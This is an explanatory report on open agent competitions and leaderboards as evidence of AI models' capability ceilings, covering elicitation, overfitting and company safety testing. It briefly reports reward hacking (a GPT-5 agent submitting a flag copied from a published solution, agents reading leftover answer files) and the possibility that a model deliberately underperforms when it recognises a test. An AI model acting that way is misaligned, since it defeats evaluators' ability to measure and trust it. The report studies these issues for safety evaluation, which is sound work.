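# Open agent competitions as evidence of what AI models can do at most, and the risk of leaderboard overfitting

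## What is an open agent competition, and what would a capability ceiling be?

An open agent competition is a contest in which outside teams build software around AI models, run it on a shared set of tasks, and compete for the best score. Most last between a weekend and several months, but a few never close. Entrants often start from the same commercial models, so two entries may differ only in the software around them. People who work on AI safety follow the results because a score that many rival teams have pushed upwards might indicate the most a model can do. This maximum is harder to establish than what a model usually does, and some decisions about releasing a model depend on it.

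### The parts of an agent

Capture-the-flag contests (CTFs) are made up of security exercises in which entrants must recover a secret string, or "flag", to prove they have solved the task. For example, an entrant might receive a compiled program without its source code and have to find the flag that the organisers have hidden inside it. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, point out that such tasks are easy to grade because a computer can check whether an entrant has the flag.

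The model is the trained system that takes in text and produces text. On its own it can describe how someone might take the program apart, but it cannot run anything. For that it needs a scaffold, which is the software around the model, such as prompts, tools, memory, a control loop and retries. Many authors call this a harness. The model and scaffold together make an agent. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes a simple scaffold, Terminus 2, which comes with Terminal-Bench, a standard set of command-line tasks. Each task consists of a written instruction, an isolated computing environment, a test program that checks the outcome, and a worked solution. Terminus 2 requires the model to reply in a fixed format with an analysis of the situation, a plan, the commands to run next, and a statement of whether the task is complete. The scaffold enters the commands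 in a terminal, returns the screen output to the model, and repeats. With the compiled program, the first round might list the readable text in the file, a later round might translate part of the machine code, and a still later one might try a candidate flag.

Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a given model on a given task. Much of this work is mundane. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports on a capture-the-flag (CTF) competition that Petrov and Volkov organised at the research group Palisade. One entrant spent 17 hours adapting existing scaffolds. Most of the changes were to prompts, which discouraged the model from guessing the flag from its likely meaning, made it inspect the files before settling on a strategy, and recommended tools that a language model finds easier to use. Another team spent about 500 hours on a scaffold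 of its own. Neither team's scaffold work changed the underlying model.

Under-elicitation means testing a model in a way that leaves its measured performance below what it could reach. The evaluation organisation METR (2024) sorts an agent's failures by how easily someone could fix them. "Spurious" failures, such as when a bug cuts off the task instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or it submits an unchecked answer with most of its text allowance unused, take little work to fix, and the fixes help on nearly every task. "Real" failures, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. "Tradeoffs" have an easy fix that helps on the tasks at hand but may do harm on others, such as extra code that lets an agent read one awkward website. A team that makes many fixes of this last kind will see its score rise without knowing how much of the gain would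 carry over to other tasks. METR called its scheme a set of informed guesses and had not tested whether the categories are accurate.

### Three formats

The oldest format is the timed event, in which everyone works on new tasks against the clock. CTFs usually take this form, and AI agents now enter them alongside people. *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) reports that an AI entrant came 18th in the general division at the final of Codegate 2026, a two-day hacking contest in Seoul in July. Organisers differ over how to rank such entrants. The Hackfest CTF of 2026 kept separate scoreboards for teams with and without AI, according to *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed* by its team lead, dax (2026). Rankings also depend on what is measured. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes contests on the Hack The Box platform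 in which teams with AI assistance worked faster but the top human team solved more challenges. Hackathons are also short but often have no common score. Entrants to Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), a weekend event open to anyone, submit a project and a written report. These can show that something is possible, but they give no scale for comparing agents.

Entrants in a timed event can do little to fit their agents to the tasks, because the tasks are new. They also have little time for elicitation once they have seen what the tasks require, so a poor result may reflect the time limit more than the model's ability.

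A prize contest with a hidden final test gives entrants more time. The organisers divide the tasks into a public set, which entrants can see or at least get scores on while the contest runs, and a hidden set, which decides the prizes. Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, made this arrangement familiar. Researchers also split tasks this way outside contests. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), agents that work on improving other agents could practise on 36 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the other 53 were held out for scoring. The researchers balanced the two sets by difficulty, because otherwise a gap between the scores might show only that one set was easier. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST, the US standards agency, has adopted the same principle in a programme that scores models on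 blind test data without offering a prize.

A standing leaderboard takes submissions all year and ranks them on the same tasks, often for as long as the benchmark (the fixed set of tasks) stays in use. Entrants therefore have a long time to improve their scaffolds. Terminal-Bench 2.1 dates from May 2026, and by October *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) had cited a project that reached 95.3% on it by developing the scaffold. The top entry may have the better model, the better scaffold or just the larger budget, and the ranking can hide which of these explains its position. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, built a leaderboard to separate these factors. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, a total of 21,730 runs costing about $40,000, and reported each agent's cost alongside its accuracy. Before then, only two of the nine benchmarks had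 results for four or more of these models with the same scaffold.

### The capability ceiling

A model's capability ceiling is the best performance anyone could get from it, unchanged, on a kind of task, within a stated budget and level of access. METR uses a similar idea in its guidelines, where it asks evaluators to estimate what a model could do with plausible amounts of further enhancement, and to state at the end that they do not expect another team to improve on the result by much.

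A capability ceiling has a definite value only for a given budget and level of access. The budget covers developers' time, money and computing power. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, shows that one model did substantially better on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions when it had more computation for each answer. Access ranges from a customer who can only send the model text to someone who holds the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and can train it further. Company staff may also have a version without safety training, which refuses fewer requests. The ceiling can therefore be much lower for a customer than for someone who has stolen the weights.

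A ceiling also needs a date, because people can get more out of the same model as prices fall, new tools appear and they learn better ways to use it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a security benchmark that a model had nearly always failed but always passed with a later scaffold and several attempts. The earlier result was accurate when it was recorded, but it was a poor predictor of what another team would get from the model.

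In practice, a ceiling of this kind would mean that more work eventually stops improving results. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven systems, suggests as a hypothesis that, for a fixed model and fixed tasks, success rises steeply with the first few additions to a scaffold and then flattens, but it does not measure the curve. Even a clear plateau might show only that one way of building scaffolds had reached its limit.

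*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) also observes that a scaffold may supply an ability instead of revealing one the model already had. If an entrant writes a program that cracks a whole class of puzzles and the model merely starts it, the score mostly reflects the entrant's work. This matters less for questions about misuse, since an attacker could write the same program, than for claims about the model itself. Organizers who want to support a claim about the model have to state which tools the contest allows.

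### Why safety decisions need an upper bound

A company that releases a model on the grounds that it is too weak to be dangerous is making a claim about the most the model can do. Researchers who study safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, call this an inability argument. In the demanding form given in *Safety Cases* (2024), the system could not cause unacceptable harm even if its developer published it and removed every restriction. Google DeepMind made an explicit inability argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recounts. A successful run cannot establish such a claim, because it shows only what the model can do at least (a lower bound). The argument needs a limit on what the model can do at most (an upper bound), and a failed run supplies one only if nobody relevant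 could have done better. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations of observed behaviour cannot provide this limit in general, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether their elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do, was optimal. They think a narrower claim may be possible for misuse, where evaluators need only be better at elicitation than the likely attackers. Goemans and colleagues similarly argue that a model that might help an amateur calls for modest elicitation, while one that might help a state calls for the best available, and that a state may own private data no evaluator can match. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers also requires signatories to use elicitation that minimises under-elicitation and matches the capabilities of potential misusers, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous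 Capability Evaluations* (2025).

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that developers will rely on inability arguments at first and need other arguments once models cross dangerous thresholds. Until then, the gap between a model's test score and its capability ceiling matters in practice.

### An accounting identity

Several things separate the two, and it helps to write them down:

**best observed score = ceiling − shortfall from weak elicitation + inflation from overfitting, leaks or cheating + chance error**

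All terms are in points on the same scale, such as the percentage of tasks solved, and the ceiling counts only genuine solutions to tasks of the given kind. The shortfall is the performance the best team failed to get from the model. It can go unnoticed. Kapoor and colleagues note that scaffolds sometimes fail silently, so that a software fault is mistaken for a weakness in the model.

Inflation means score gains that would disappear on new tasks under honest grading. Some of it is adaptive overfitting, where competitors use earlier scores on the same tasks to choose each new attempt. Some is contamination, where the tasks or their answers were in the model's training data. Some is reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score through a loophole without doing the task. According to NIST, such cheating exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how its designers built it.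 In one case NIST recorded, an agent running GPT-5 found a published solution to a security challenge online and submitted the flag from it.

Chance error is the part of a score due to luck. If an agent has a two-in-three chance of succeeding on each of 100 independent tasks, its score will typically be four or five points above or below its average. The winner's luck is more likely to have been good, because good luck helps entrants come first.

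Now suppose, with invented numbers, that the ceiling is 70, the shortfall 15, the inflation 12 and the chance error zero. The best observed score is 70 − 15 + 12 = 67. That is only three points from the ceiling, and an onlooker might congratulate the organisers on their accuracy. They would have done nothing to earn it, since other combinations give the same score:

| Case | Ceiling | Shortfall | Inflation | Chance error | Observed score |
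|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 15 | 12 | 0 | 67 |
| B | 90 | 30 | 7 | 0 | 67 |
| C | 58 | 3 | 12 | 0 | 67 |

If a company treats 75 as the point at which a model becomes dangerous, calling this model safe would be right in cases A and C but badly wrong in case B. The company can't tell from the score of 67 which case it is in.

There is also no reason to expect the two large errors to cancel, since they have different causes and the same activity can change both. If case A began with a shortfall of 30 and inflation of 2, its score would be 42. If months of submissions then halved the shortfall and raised the inflation to 12, the leaderboard would show a gain of 25 points, 15 from better elicitation and 10 from inflation. Which error matters depends on who uses the result. A customer who installs the winning agent and gives it new tasks should expect a score of 55 rather than 67, because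 the inflation applies only to the old tasks. An attacker with a better scaffold but the same budget and access might reach 70.

The identity holds by definition, so it doesn't show how large any term is. Each term needs its own evidence. Another team can test for a shortfall by trying to beat the score. Testing the agents on new tasks and reading their logs closely can reveal inflation. Repeated runs show how much luck affects the score. Statistical models, such as those NIST applied to 22 AI models on three benchmarks, can estimate how uncertain a score is as a measure of performance on untested tasks.

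Public accounts of AI risk already cite contest results. The announcement of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, carried by AAP as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, cited an agent's place among the top 5% of teams in a security competition. Petrov and Volkov would like to see more of this. They worry that a single team testing a model in-house may miss abilities that a crowd of competitors would find, and they consider prizes a cheap way to look for them. The opposite worry is that scores overstate what agents can do. Teams that compete on a fixed set of tasks learn those tasks, and their scores can keep rising after their agents have stopped getting better at anything else.

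## What have open competitions drawn out of AI models that earlier tests missed?

Petrov and Volkov held their contests because two published security tests had greatly underestimated AI models' abilities. In Meta's CyberSecEval 2, models succeeded on 5% of exercises about buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error, and on 24% of those about more advanced memory errors. Researchers in Google's Naptime project then rebuilt the agent, with changes that Petrov and Volkov describe as straightforward, and reached 100% and 76%.

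The other test was InterCode-CTF, a set of security puzzles at about high-school level. The original study reported a success rate of 40%. A Palisade team that included Petrov and Volkov reached 92% after five weeks of elicitation. The team names GPT-4o as the model behind both figures, but the study it cites for the 40% dates from 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so a newer model may explain part of the gain. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) reports that the team's best agent solved 81 of 85 usable tasks with five attempts at each, so extra attempts may also explain part of the gain.

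In both cases, one expert team found what an earlier team had missed. These cases show that a first test can greatly underestimate what a model can do, but they don't show that correcting the estimate takes a competition. For evidence of that, Petrov and Volkov relied on two events in March 2025.

### Two contests in March 2025

The first event, AI vs. Humans, ran for 48 hours on the training platform Hack The Box. Its 20 challenges covered cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), and agents could solve them all on their own machines. The organisers wanted AI to solve about half, and set the difficulty by testing one of their own agents, React&Plan, on older Hack The Box tasks. But four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20. Some agents entered a second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, a week later.

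| Agent | Entered by | AI vs. Humans: solved (of 20) | Rank | Cyber Apocalypse: solved (of 62) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Start-up | 19 | 20 | 20 | 859 |
| Claude Code | Palisade | 19 | 21 | 5 | 2,496 |
| FCT | AI company | 19 | 30 | – | – |
| Imperturbable | Individual | 19 | 33 | – | – |
| Cyagent | Researchers | 18 | 34 | – | – |
| Project S1ngularity | Individual | 14 | 65 | – | – |
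| React&Plan | Palisade | 14 | 66 | 2 | 3,199 |
| Aider | Palisade | – | – | 3 | 2,953 |

The organisers had expected about ten solutions and got 19. But React&Plan, the agent they had used to set the difficulty, solved 14, so four of the nine extra solutions came from luck or from challenges that were easier than planned, and only five came from better agents.

An agent's percentile also depends on which teams are counted. Petrov and Volkov place the best agent in the top 5% because it came 20th among 403 registered teams. Only 158 of those teams solved anything, and 20th out of 158 is in the top 13%. At Cyber Apocalypse, 859th place is roughly the top tenth of the 8,129 registered teams, but only about the top fifth of the 3,994 that solved at least one challenge. The registration totals include teams that never tried. Counting only teams that solved something leaves out those that tried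 and failed, but it is probably closer to what a reader has in mind when an agent "beats 90% of teams".

Among the agents with 19 solutions, rank depended only on speed. Anthropic entered its model Claude and came 30th, which is the position Palisade lists for FCT. The employee in charge was moving house and started the agent 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculated that Claude would have been the fastest AI entrant if it had started on time.

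Cyber Apocalypse was harder and more varied. About two thirds of its challenges required an agent to interact with another machine, and Palisade had not designed its scaffold for that. Palisade's best agent, Claude Code, had tied with CAI a week earlier but solved only five challenges here, a quarter as many as CAI. Palisade's other two agents solved three and two. Anyone who saw only Palisade's results would have badly underestimated what agents could do on these tasks.

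Even CAI's 20 solutions may have been well short of its best. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that CAI's developers stopped running it after about three hours, when it was 22nd, and that it fell to 859th as other teams kept working. The developers sell the agent and have an interest in the more flattering rank, but after this and similar experiences at later contests, they rebuilt it to recover from errors and run for days.

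Because some challenges at Cyber Apocalypse went unsolved, Petrov and Volkov could estimate a time horizon, METR's measure of how long people typically need for tasks that AI completes half the time. They timed people on each challenge from their first look at the files to submitting the flag, and estimated a horizon of about an hour for a median participant. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* gives 78 minutes for a comparison with the top 1% of human teams. Both figures are rough because the human times may include meals and sleep, which would lengthen the horizon, and CAI's early stop may have shortened it. Petrov and Volkov overstate the result when they write that agents can "reliably" solve one-hour challenges, since the horizon is based on success only half the time.

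### Elicitation bounties

Based on these results, Petrov and Volkov proposed elicitation bounties, which are prizes for getting the best performance out of AI on a chosen kind of task. Hundreds of CTFs take place every year, and government agencies could pay for AI tracks at some of them. AI companies could then compare the results with their own tests, while CTF organisers would gain entrants and publicity. Petrov and Volkov expect the tracks to need little or no outside funding once they are popular.

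The main attraction is the low price. The whole prize pool was $7,500, but the work cost far more. CAI's developers earned $750 for 500 hours of scaffold work by finishing first among the AI teams. They could afford this because they were building a general product that they could enter in many contests and sell afterwards. Even the 17-hour entry relied on other people's scaffolds. A bounty for a dangerous skill with no commercial use would not get this kind of subsidy, and would probably have to pay much more for the same effort.

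Recruitment was also harder than the organisers expected. They invited nine start-ups that work on AI for offensive security, expecting them to want to advertise a good result. None accepted, and most did not reply. Petrov and Volkov suspect that some had private customers and did not need to prove themselves publicly, while others already had a reputation from bug-bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. One of three invited researchers accepted, as did one of two AI companies. The other outside entrants, including CAI's developers, came forward on their own. The field therefore left out most of the specialist companies Palisade had approached, which may have had some of the best scaffolds.

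### How much did the crowd add?

AI vs. Humans had only five outside teams, and none solved more challenges than the organiser, Palisade. Palisade's better agent was Claude Code, a commercial coding agent from Anthropic, with prompts written for CTFs. It solved 19 challenges, as many as any other agent, so Palisade could have learned that agents were capable of 19 without inviting anyone. The outside entries added confirmation, since several differently built agents stopped at the same total.

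An outsider did much better than Palisade at Cyber Apocalypse, solving 20 challenges to Palisade's five. But this was partly because Palisade's scaffold could not work with external machines, and a second competent team could have exposed that limitation just as well as a hundred could.

NeuroGrid, a larger contest that Hack The Box held in November 2025, provides a better test. It attracted about 155 AI teams. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues won the $50,000 first prize with 41 of 45 flags. In *Neurogrid CTF*, the solo entrant 0ca (2025) describes coming fifth with 38. 0ca launched copies of an agent built on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, watched for them to stop, and prompted them to try something new when they gave up. The winning result was therefore only three flags, or about seven percentage points, better than what one person got from two commercial coding agents. The comparison is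 not exact, because the winners also used a model of their own.

Similar results have come from a live CTF where researchers ran 12 combinations of scaffold and model. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a proprietary agent scored highest, with 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams. Claude Code with the same model scored 4,600, and scaffolds built for CTFs did much worse. But commercial coding agents have no general advantage. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither Claude Code nor Codex outperformed METR's default scaffolds.

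In these cases, most of the improvement came from a second competent attempt with a good general-purpose scaffold, and the other entrants added a little more. That small gain could still matter to a safety decision, because the last few challenges to be solved are usually the hardest.

### CORE-Bench: one entry overturns a leaderboard

A single outside entry had an even larger effect on CORE-Bench. In this benchmark, an agent receives the code and data behind a scientific paper, gets the code to run, and answers questions about the results. Kapoor and colleagues included it in their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where they gave every model the same scaffold, CORE-Agent, to make the scores comparable. In late 2025, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 42% with this scaffold, below the older Opus 4.1. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, and it scored 78%.

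The leaderboard's researchers confirmed this result and published it in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Together with the leaderboard's page on *Claude Code*, it gives scores for four models with both scaffolds:

| Model | Score with CORE-Agent | Score with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

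Changing the scaffold moved Opus 4.5 from third to first and Opus 4.1 from first to last. The researchers were unsure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Either way, using the same scaffold for every model had not made the comparison fair, and it had hidden much of what the best model could do.

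Faulty grading had also hidden some of what the models could do. The automatic checks had rejected valid answers on eight tasks, sometimes over tiny rounding differences, and a ninth task had become impossible because a web link had broken. Correcting these faults raised the score from 78% to 95%. Nobody had noticed most of them when the best agents scored around 20%, because few agents reached a correct answer that the checks would reject.

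A jump from 42% to 95% could also mean that the agents had found shortcuts. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) checked the agents' logs for this in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as answers that an agent could read from files left over from an earlier run. They corrected or removed these tasks and added ten new ones, which left a set of 39. The best agent scored 100% on this set, and the next four scored 97.4%. The top agents also came close to full marks on 19 further tasks, most of them from fields that the original benchmark had not covered, such as physics and engineering. The agents could therefore reproduce results of this kind without the shortcuts.

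In the same study, Opus 4.5 scored 82% with CORE-Agent and 90% with Claude Code on the corrected tasks. The gap between the scaffolds had shrunk from 36 points to eight, which could be chance with so few tasks. Because the task set had changed, the figures do not show how much of the earlier gap was due to faulty tasks. CORE-Agent, the scaffold that had done so badly the year before, achieved the perfect score with the newer Opus 4.6. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, however, it scored only 51%, while OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, scored 95%. To find the most a model can do, an evaluator has to try several scaffolds with that model.

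Different entrants may solve different tasks, which seems a better reason to invite many of them than the hope of finding one brilliant team. Nadgir and colleagues ran Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 with three scaffolds each. For both models, no scaffold solved every task, but every task was solved by at least one. An organiser who records only the winner's score would miss this. Some of this effect comes from having three attempts instead of one, so a fair test would also give a single scaffold three attempts.

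### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, the most expensive of these contests, also produced both real gains and misleading ranks. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build systems that would find and repair security flaws in real open-source software without human help. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, where each had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credit. The top three won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

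Together, the finalists found 54 and patched 43 of the flaws that the organisers had planted. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the number of planted flaws as 70, which makes the rates 77% and 61%. Shapira cites DARPA results that give a total of 63, which makes them 86% and 68%. The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. The teams' engineering cannot explain all of the improvement, because the models had also improved and the organisers had loosened the limits on computing.

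Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the finalists' code and the competition's records. Several of the researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was also part of the winning team, Team Atlanta. Team Atlanta scored 393 points, against 219 for second place and 211 for third. It built much of its lead late in the 143-hour final, after the second- and third-place systems had stopped working. Another finalist had a low patching score because of a bug in the code that submitted its patches. A reader of the scoreboard could easily mistake these engineering failures for limits on what the models could do.

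The researchers then tried much simpler tools on the same 63 flaws. Claude Code, with a model from February 2025, patched 33 of them for about $120. An ordinary fuzzer, a program that feeds altered inputs to software until something crashes, found 34. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied such basic techniques would have ranked in the top three.

The laboratory test was much easier than the contest. Claude Code received an input that triggered each flaw, whereas the finalists had to find their own, and a flaw counted as patched if any of three runs succeeded. Most finalists also found and patched flaws that the simple tools could not. The prize money therefore led to some new capability, but the gap between first and second place is a poor measure of how much.

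### Where results stood in 2026

By 2026 agents had become common near the top of ordinary CTFs. At BSidesSF, a long-running contest of easy to medium difficulty, only one team came close to solving everything in 2025. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reports that 16 did in 2026, and that at least 25 teams solved even the least-solved challenge. The writer had come fifth in 2025, playing alone. In 2026 the writer gave Claude Code a one-line prompt on a $100-a-month plan and solved almost everything, but that was far from enough to reach the top ten.

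The top teams had automated the whole process, from downloading each challenge to submitting the flag. The winners, Veria Labs, ran several models at once on every challenge, with another model passing useful findings between them. They solved all 52 challenges, but so did 15 other teams, and a tiebreak decided their order. Veria Labs' more elaborate scaffold was faster than those of the other leading teams but solved no more of these challenges, though harder ones might have separated the teams.

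Figures from Hack The Box show how widely teams have adopted agents, but they are weaker evidence of what the agents contribute. At its 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams had an agent, according to Pogorelec. Fifteen teams completed every challenge, compared with three in 2025 and two in 2024. The median solution came 13.8 hours into the contest, down from 26 hours in 2024. But the challenges and entrants had also changed, and strong teams may adopt new tools first. Woollacott (2026), in *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box*, quotes the organisers' warning that the findings do not establish that AI made teams perform better.

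NeuroGrid allows a more direct comparison, because teams with and without AI worked on the same 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* counts 120 AI teams and 958 human teams that attempted at least one. Overall, the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio fell to 1.69, and the best human team finished all 36 challenges, four more than the best AI team. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the overall ratio partly reflects who chose to enter with an agent. People also supervised the agents, so the results are for AI with some human help.

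Agents have done much worse at the most difficult contests. In April 2025, three weeks after solving 19 of 20 challenges at AI vs. Humans, Anthropic's Claude solved none at PlaidCTF, where about 70% of teams also solved nothing. It solved none at the qualifier for DEF CON's contest later that month. At a contest run by Airbnb that June, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour but only two more in the next two days, falling from fourth place to 39th. More running time had helped CAI, but it helped Claude very little here.

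A year later, agents could do more. Include Security wrote in April 2026 that agents had apparently solved the cryptography challenges at hxp, another elite contest, without help in December 2025. They still could not solve most of the challenges at hxp or DEF CON on their own. The AI entrant placed 18th at Codegate in July 2026. Stronger models have appeared since, so these results may already be out of date. Results also depend heavily on the choice of contest. In the spring of 2025, Claude's success rate was 95% in one contest and zero in another.

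## Do AI companies' own tests understate dangerous capabilities?

Open competitions are a useful check on AI companies only if the companies' own tests miss something. Companies test new models for dangerous abilities before release and usually publish the results in a report called a system card. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the companies' safety practices, argued that most of these reports did not support their conclusions. Stein-Perlman said that the companies' elicitation was weak, and also that they did not explain why their results, which often looked strong, were evidence of safety.

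### Weak elicitation

The clearest example comes from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On part of it, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the older Sonnet 3.6. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same part. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between the two models in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but did not say why, so something other than elicitation may explain part of the gap between testers.

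The number of attempts can matter just as much. Google DeepMind gave its model one attempt at its only test of AI research ability and reported a score of about 0.15. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed only one attempt on such tasks. The higher score is the better guide when a user can easily check results, for example by running a program, and keep the best one, while the lower score is more relevant when each failed attempt takes weeks of laboratory work.

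Stein-Perlman concluded that models' reported abilities were well below their true abilities, sometimes massively so. Stein-Perlman described the supporting examples as cherry-picked, since a systematic analysis was impossible because companies published too little about how they elicited models' abilities. The examples show that large shortfalls occurred but not how often, so they don't fully support the general conclusion.

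*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) credits the evaluation organisation Apollo Research with describing an "evals gap" in 2024. In the paper's account, this is the gap between what a model can do and what it shows a naive tester.

Gringras and Salahshoor also show how small losses could compound. If nine features of a test, such as its tools, scaffold and reasoning settings, each preserve 95% of a model's performance, together they preserve 0.95⁹, or 63%. If each preserves 90%, only 39% is left. They acknowledge that treating the features as independent is a simplification, since a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another.

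### Results without an argument

The second criticism would hold even if the companies' tests drew out everything their models can do. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Its model o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI said the fourth was becoming too easy to be informative. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below its danger threshold, without saying what result would have led it to a different conclusion.

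Other companies left similar gaps. Google DeepMind based its claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro's biological abilities on six multiple-choice tests and did not compare the model with people. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests decided the outcome. On three simulated computer networks, it reported only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of the three. Stein-Perlman accepted that Google DeepMind's cybersecurity scores were low enough to suggest safety, but the company had not said what score would cause concern.

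Companies could easily fix these omissions by writing down their reasoning, but some of that reasoning may not exist. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds, the median score was 17%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the 12 would have scored only 39%. The study covers written commitments, so a company's actual practice could be better or worse.

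There has been some progress since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a threshold for each of its biology tests and explains its source, often a survey of experts. It also notes that some thresholds were hard to set. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that inform each threshold decision from those that are only informational.

### Why an in-house test might come out low

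Testers often have little time. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the non-profit SecureBio, describes an outside assessment of biological risk. SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October 2026 and delivered its first findings four days later. OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November, SecureBio finished its report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The assessment took 18 days, about half the time Palisade's team spent raising the score on a single older benchmark. A company's own staff can start earlier, but the model may keep changing while they test it.

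A single team decides what to try based on its own assumptions, and nobody else may notice when one is wrong. Safety training also makes tests understate capabilities, because a model that refuses a question is scored as if it didn't know the answer.

Limited testing budgets can also hide capabilities. When OpenAI's security experts set GPT-6 Astra to attack a web browser, the model produced its first working exploit after 29 hours, so a test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. Irregular, an outside security company, gave the same model ten long attack scenarios. Astra completed nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59%, so it would probably have completed far fewer with a single attempt at each.

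Companies also have little to gain from finding danger. High scores on coding benchmarks attract customers, but on tests of dangerous abilities they can delay a release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, defines a "High" and a "Critical" level for each kind of dangerous ability, and at the Critical level the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Testers therefore have a reason to stop looking once a model has scored below the threshold, even if everyone involved is honest. Internal audits could counteract this, but seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored zero on whether their policies include them.

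Finally, a model that recognised a test might underperform on purpose, and a better scaffold would not necessarily prevent this.

### What companies do about it

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* accepts much of the criticism. It calls any one-time elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use, since scaffolds keep improving. It says OpenAI's tests should approximate everything an attacker could get out of the model by using the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds, and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to publish a model's weights, the tests should also include further training.

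AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published on Stein-Perlman's website, objects that the whole point of these tests is to establish an upper bound on what a model can do. The framework supports this objection. If a model stays below the thresholds on the automated tests, OpenAI's safety advisers may conclude that it lacks the dangerous capability, which treats a lower bound as an upper bound.

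OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* narrows the gap by adding safety margins. The company says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is the right approach for a safety decision, but someone still has to judge when a low score is enough to rule out the danger. The companies have not agreed on this. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, writes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that it remains unclear what combination of evidence is needed, and that elicitation methods vary too much for easy comparison between companies.

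OpenAI's framework calls for testing a model that hardly ever refuses. But in the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI tested whether Astra could help novices make biological weapons and reported scores from a model that refused many of the questions. It compensated by calculating a second score that counted every refusal as a correct answer.

| Biology test | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
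|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

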